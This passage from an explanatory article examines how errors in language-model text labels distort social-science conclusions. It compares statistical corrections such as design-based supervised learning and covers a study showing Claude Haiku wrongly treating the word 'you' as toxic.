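Baumann and colleagues call closeness to the threshold the strongest predictor, but this is true only if it is combined with the first row. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive nearly 70% of the time. Researchers can't see that p-value, but they can see the one from the model's own labels, and wrong conclusions were also most common when that was close to 0.05.

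Prompt wording may still matter despite the tiny share for prompts, because the regression holds F1 constant. A prompt can affect a conclusion by changing F1, which differed by more than ten points on average between a model's best and worst prompts. The regression also includes only whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, not how it was phrased.

McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested these choices more systematically on four political-science tasks, including classifying economic sentiment and the topics of party manifestos. They ran six open-weight models on identical hardware, with and without labelled examples, and with three prompt styles: a standard prompt, one that gave the model a persona, and one that asked it to reason before answering. The newest models dated from mid-2025.

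McLaren and colleagues found that no model or prompt style was best on every task. Personas and reasoning sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and a middle-sized model often matched or beat the largest in its family. Baumann and colleagues' averages show the same levelling off, with a risk of 31.5% for Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters and 31.8% with 72 billion. McLaren and colleagues measured only the quality of the labels, not the conclusions drawn from them. But if the best choice changes from task to task, a published recommendation can't identify it for a new study. McLaren and colleagues advise researchers to freeze the codebook and compare several set-ups on human-coded texts.

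### Correcting a regression with human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrected the share of antagonizing tweets in Germany by subtracting the model's average error. In a regression, the error can differ from one group to another, so researchers need a correction for each text. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed one called design-based supervised learning, which works as follows:

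1. Draw a random sample of texts, with a known chance of selection for each, and have experts label them.
2. Use the sample to learn how to predict the expert label from the model's label and other information, such as the region. To avoid overfitting, fit the predictor on some of the coded texts and apply it to others.
3. Give every text a corrected value:

   corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / chance of selection

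   The second term applies only to texts that the experts labelled.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values instead of the model's labels.

Suppose experts label a random 10% of posts, and the model's prediction for one post is 0.3. If the post is not selected, its value stays at 0.3. If it is selected and the experts label it opposed (coded 1), its value becomes 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.1 = 7.3. Over many repetitions of the draw, the post's value averages 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, which is the correct label. Any other prediction would give the same average. The method therefore assumes nothing about the model's accuracy and requires only that the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and that no chance is zero.

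Confidence-driven inference, which Gligorić and colleagues introduced, also chooses which texts people should label. The model labels every text and outputs its confidence in each label. People label a first batch, and a small program learns from these labels to predict where the model is likely to be wrong. Texts with a higher predicted error are more likely to be drawn next for people to label. In Baumann and colleagues' version, a tenth of the sampling remains random so that every text can be selected. The final estimate weights each human label by the inverse of its text's chance of selection and includes a tuning factor like the λ in the German example.

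Both methods remove false differences, but they can also miss real ones. Return to the first row of the table of errors, with 50,000 posts from each region and experts labelling 500 of each:

| Method | Estimated difference between the regions (true difference: 0) |
|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 4.5 points ± 0.4 |
| Experts' 1,000 labels alone | 0 ± 3.7 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 0 ± 3.1 |

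The corrected estimate is right on average, but its margin of error is seven times as wide. If the regions differed by two points, an analysis using design-based supervised learning would miss the difference about three times in four. An analysis using uncorrected labels would detect it easily if the model's error rates were the same in both regions, but researchers can't know that without human labels.

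Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. The simplest replaces the model's labels with human ones where they exist. This changes little when people have labelled 100 of 10,000 texts, and it gave false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Using 100 human labels without the model lowered that rate to around 10%. Confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives substantially. But these two corrections raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction.

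The claim that 100 human labels "outperform" 100,000 model labels holds only for false positives. A sample too small to show much can easily avoid them. For example, if a label applies to 20% of one group and 30% of another, a test using 50 human labels from each group would miss the difference about four times in five. Random guessing also produced few false positives.

Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest combined risk, about 20%. Baumann and colleagues suggest the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels when missing a real difference is the greater worry, as in a replication. That is hard to recommend, because the mixture finds a difference in a third of the cases where none exists, so finding one provides little evidence that it is real.

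### How far to trust the benchmark

The study counts a conclusion as wrong if it differs from the one reached with the human labels. But the conclusion from the human labels also comes from a significance test on a limited number of texts. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study records a false positive, though the two estimates may be almost the same.

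Baumann and colleagues checked this by testing whether the two estimates differed significantly. When the conclusions disagreed, the estimates differed significantly 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, roughly four in ten, the "wrong" conclusion could be a small shift across the threshold. When the conclusions agreed, the estimates still differed significantly in 21% to 28% of cases, so counting only conflicting conclusions misses some real distortions.

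Another check allowed for the possibility that a significant result from human labels was due to chance. In this analysis, the adjustment raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from 19.7% to 31.3%. False negatives and wrong signs became rarer, and the combined risk changed little on average.

About 20% of conclusions were wrong even with 1,000 human labels, which helps put the 31% in perspective. Those labels came from the reference set, so by the study's definition they contained no errors, and the wrong conclusions arose only because the sample was smaller. The comparison also favours the human labels, because the 1,000 texts could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, and a sample that large usually gives the same result as the full dataset.

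The study did not have a second team of coders label the same texts for comparison. The doctoral students who relabelled political texts for Nakamura and colleagues often disagreed, so two human teams would presumably reach different conclusions fairly often. Until someone measures how often, nobody can say how much of the 31% is specific to language models.

Baumann and colleagues dropped the texts on which human coders disagreed. This probably makes the models look better than they would in practice, because models had the most trouble with such texts in the pregnancy and vaccination studies. The choice of hypotheses may make the models look worse. More than half compared texts split by keyword, and because a model processes the keywords when it labels a text, its errors are more likely to correlate with them than with, say, the date of a post. This may have raised the false positive rate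 above that of a study of trends over time.

### When errors matter less

In their talk slides *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) argue that "misclassification is rarely going to overturn conclusions". They look at a slightly different problem, in which the model's label is the explanatory variable, as in a study of whether offensive posts get more replies than other posts. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the true label, the outcome and the other variables, they pull the estimated effect towards zero without reversing it.

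Bisbee and Spirling tested this on Törnberg's task of identifying a politician's party from a single tweet, using 14 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1. The two parties were evenly balanced, and the errors were almost unrelated to party. A correction based on the model's false positive and false negative rates worked well for outcomes unrelated to the errors.

In their other, harder case, human coders had labelled 28% of the social media posts offensive. GPT-4 missed 34% of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Bisbee and Spirling warn that the correction can fail or inflate the estimate when errors depend on the true label in this way.

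Even if these errors are unrelated to anything else, they shrink the estimated effect. At those rates, 63% of the posts GPT-4 flags are really offensive, as are 13% of those it doesn't flag, so comparing the two groups gives about half the true effect. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error also falls by about half. An effect six standard errors from zero would still be significant, but one at three standard errors would drop to about one and a half and no longer be significant.

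This accounts for much of the contrast with Baumann and colleagues. When errors are unrelated to the groups, strong effects usually survive and weak ones disappear. False negatives were the most common mistake in the retest, but a quarter of the hypotheses with no difference produced a false positive, which is hard to explain if errors merely shrink effects. Bisbee and Spirling also conclude that researchers need a reference sample to check whether the errors are harmless, though they allow that a cutting-edge model could label it instead of people.

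### Errors that follow a reply's place in a conversation

Current models still make the harmful kind of error. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied the common belief that online discussions become more toxic as they get more replies. Much of the evidence came from Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool, which closes at the end of 2026 and will likely be replaced by language models. Yue and Vance compared language models' labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites.

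With each level of reply, the toxic share falls by 0.12 percentage points in the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points in those from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model. It also rises in the labels from the larger Sonnet 5.5.

Haiku's false positives rise with thread depth mainly because it is more likely to label a comment toxic if it contains the word "you", and deeper replies address another person more often. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of these groups. When Yue and Vance rewrote the comments in the third person, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's shrank by two-thirds.

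Yue and Vance tested whether the crowd had missed a subtle rudeness that Haiku detects. In comments where no rater saw any toxicity or insult, Haiku's false positives rose just as steeply with the number of "you"s. Raters who could also see the comment being answered found no rise with depth either.

Yue and Vance show that the trend a model reports has two parts:

reported trend = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true trend + errors that follow position

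For Haiku, sensitivity minus the false positive rate is about 0.46, so the trend is 0.46 × (−0.12) + 0.985 = 0.93. The Rogan–Gladen type of correction divides the whole sum by 0.46. That restores the true trend in the first part but also more than doubles the second:

−0.12 + 0.985 / 0.46 = 2.02

The correction therefore moves the estimate from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, further from the crowd's estimate of −0.12. Yue and Vance simulated this correction for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and pattern, using 2,000 human labels for each. In 89% of the combinations, the 95% intervals contained the human result less than 90% of the time.

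High agreement with the crowd doesn't rule out a false trend. A labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could in theory produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, depending on where its few errors fell. Real errors rarely fall in such extreme patterns, and labellers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a pattern in this study. But Haiku's kappa was only about 0.25, and improving its agreement did not reliably help. Of four prompts, the one that produced the best agreement with the crowd made the false rise steeper, and so did telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself.

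Methods that compare the model with human labels text by text, such as design-based supervised learning, don't assume constant error rates, so they avoid this flaw. However, a small human sample may include few of the texts that matter most for a trend. Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, has people label more of the comments that weigh most in the pattern and are hardest to predict, then adjusts for their chance of selection. In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its intervals were about three-quarters as wide as those of design-based supervised learning. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

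Researchers can look for such errors in any study with a human-labelled sample. They take only the texts that people placed outside the class and test whether the model flags them more often in one group than the other, or at one depth than another. On the news comments, Haiku's false-positive rate rose by 1.02 points per level of depth, compared with 0.01 for a single crowd worker.
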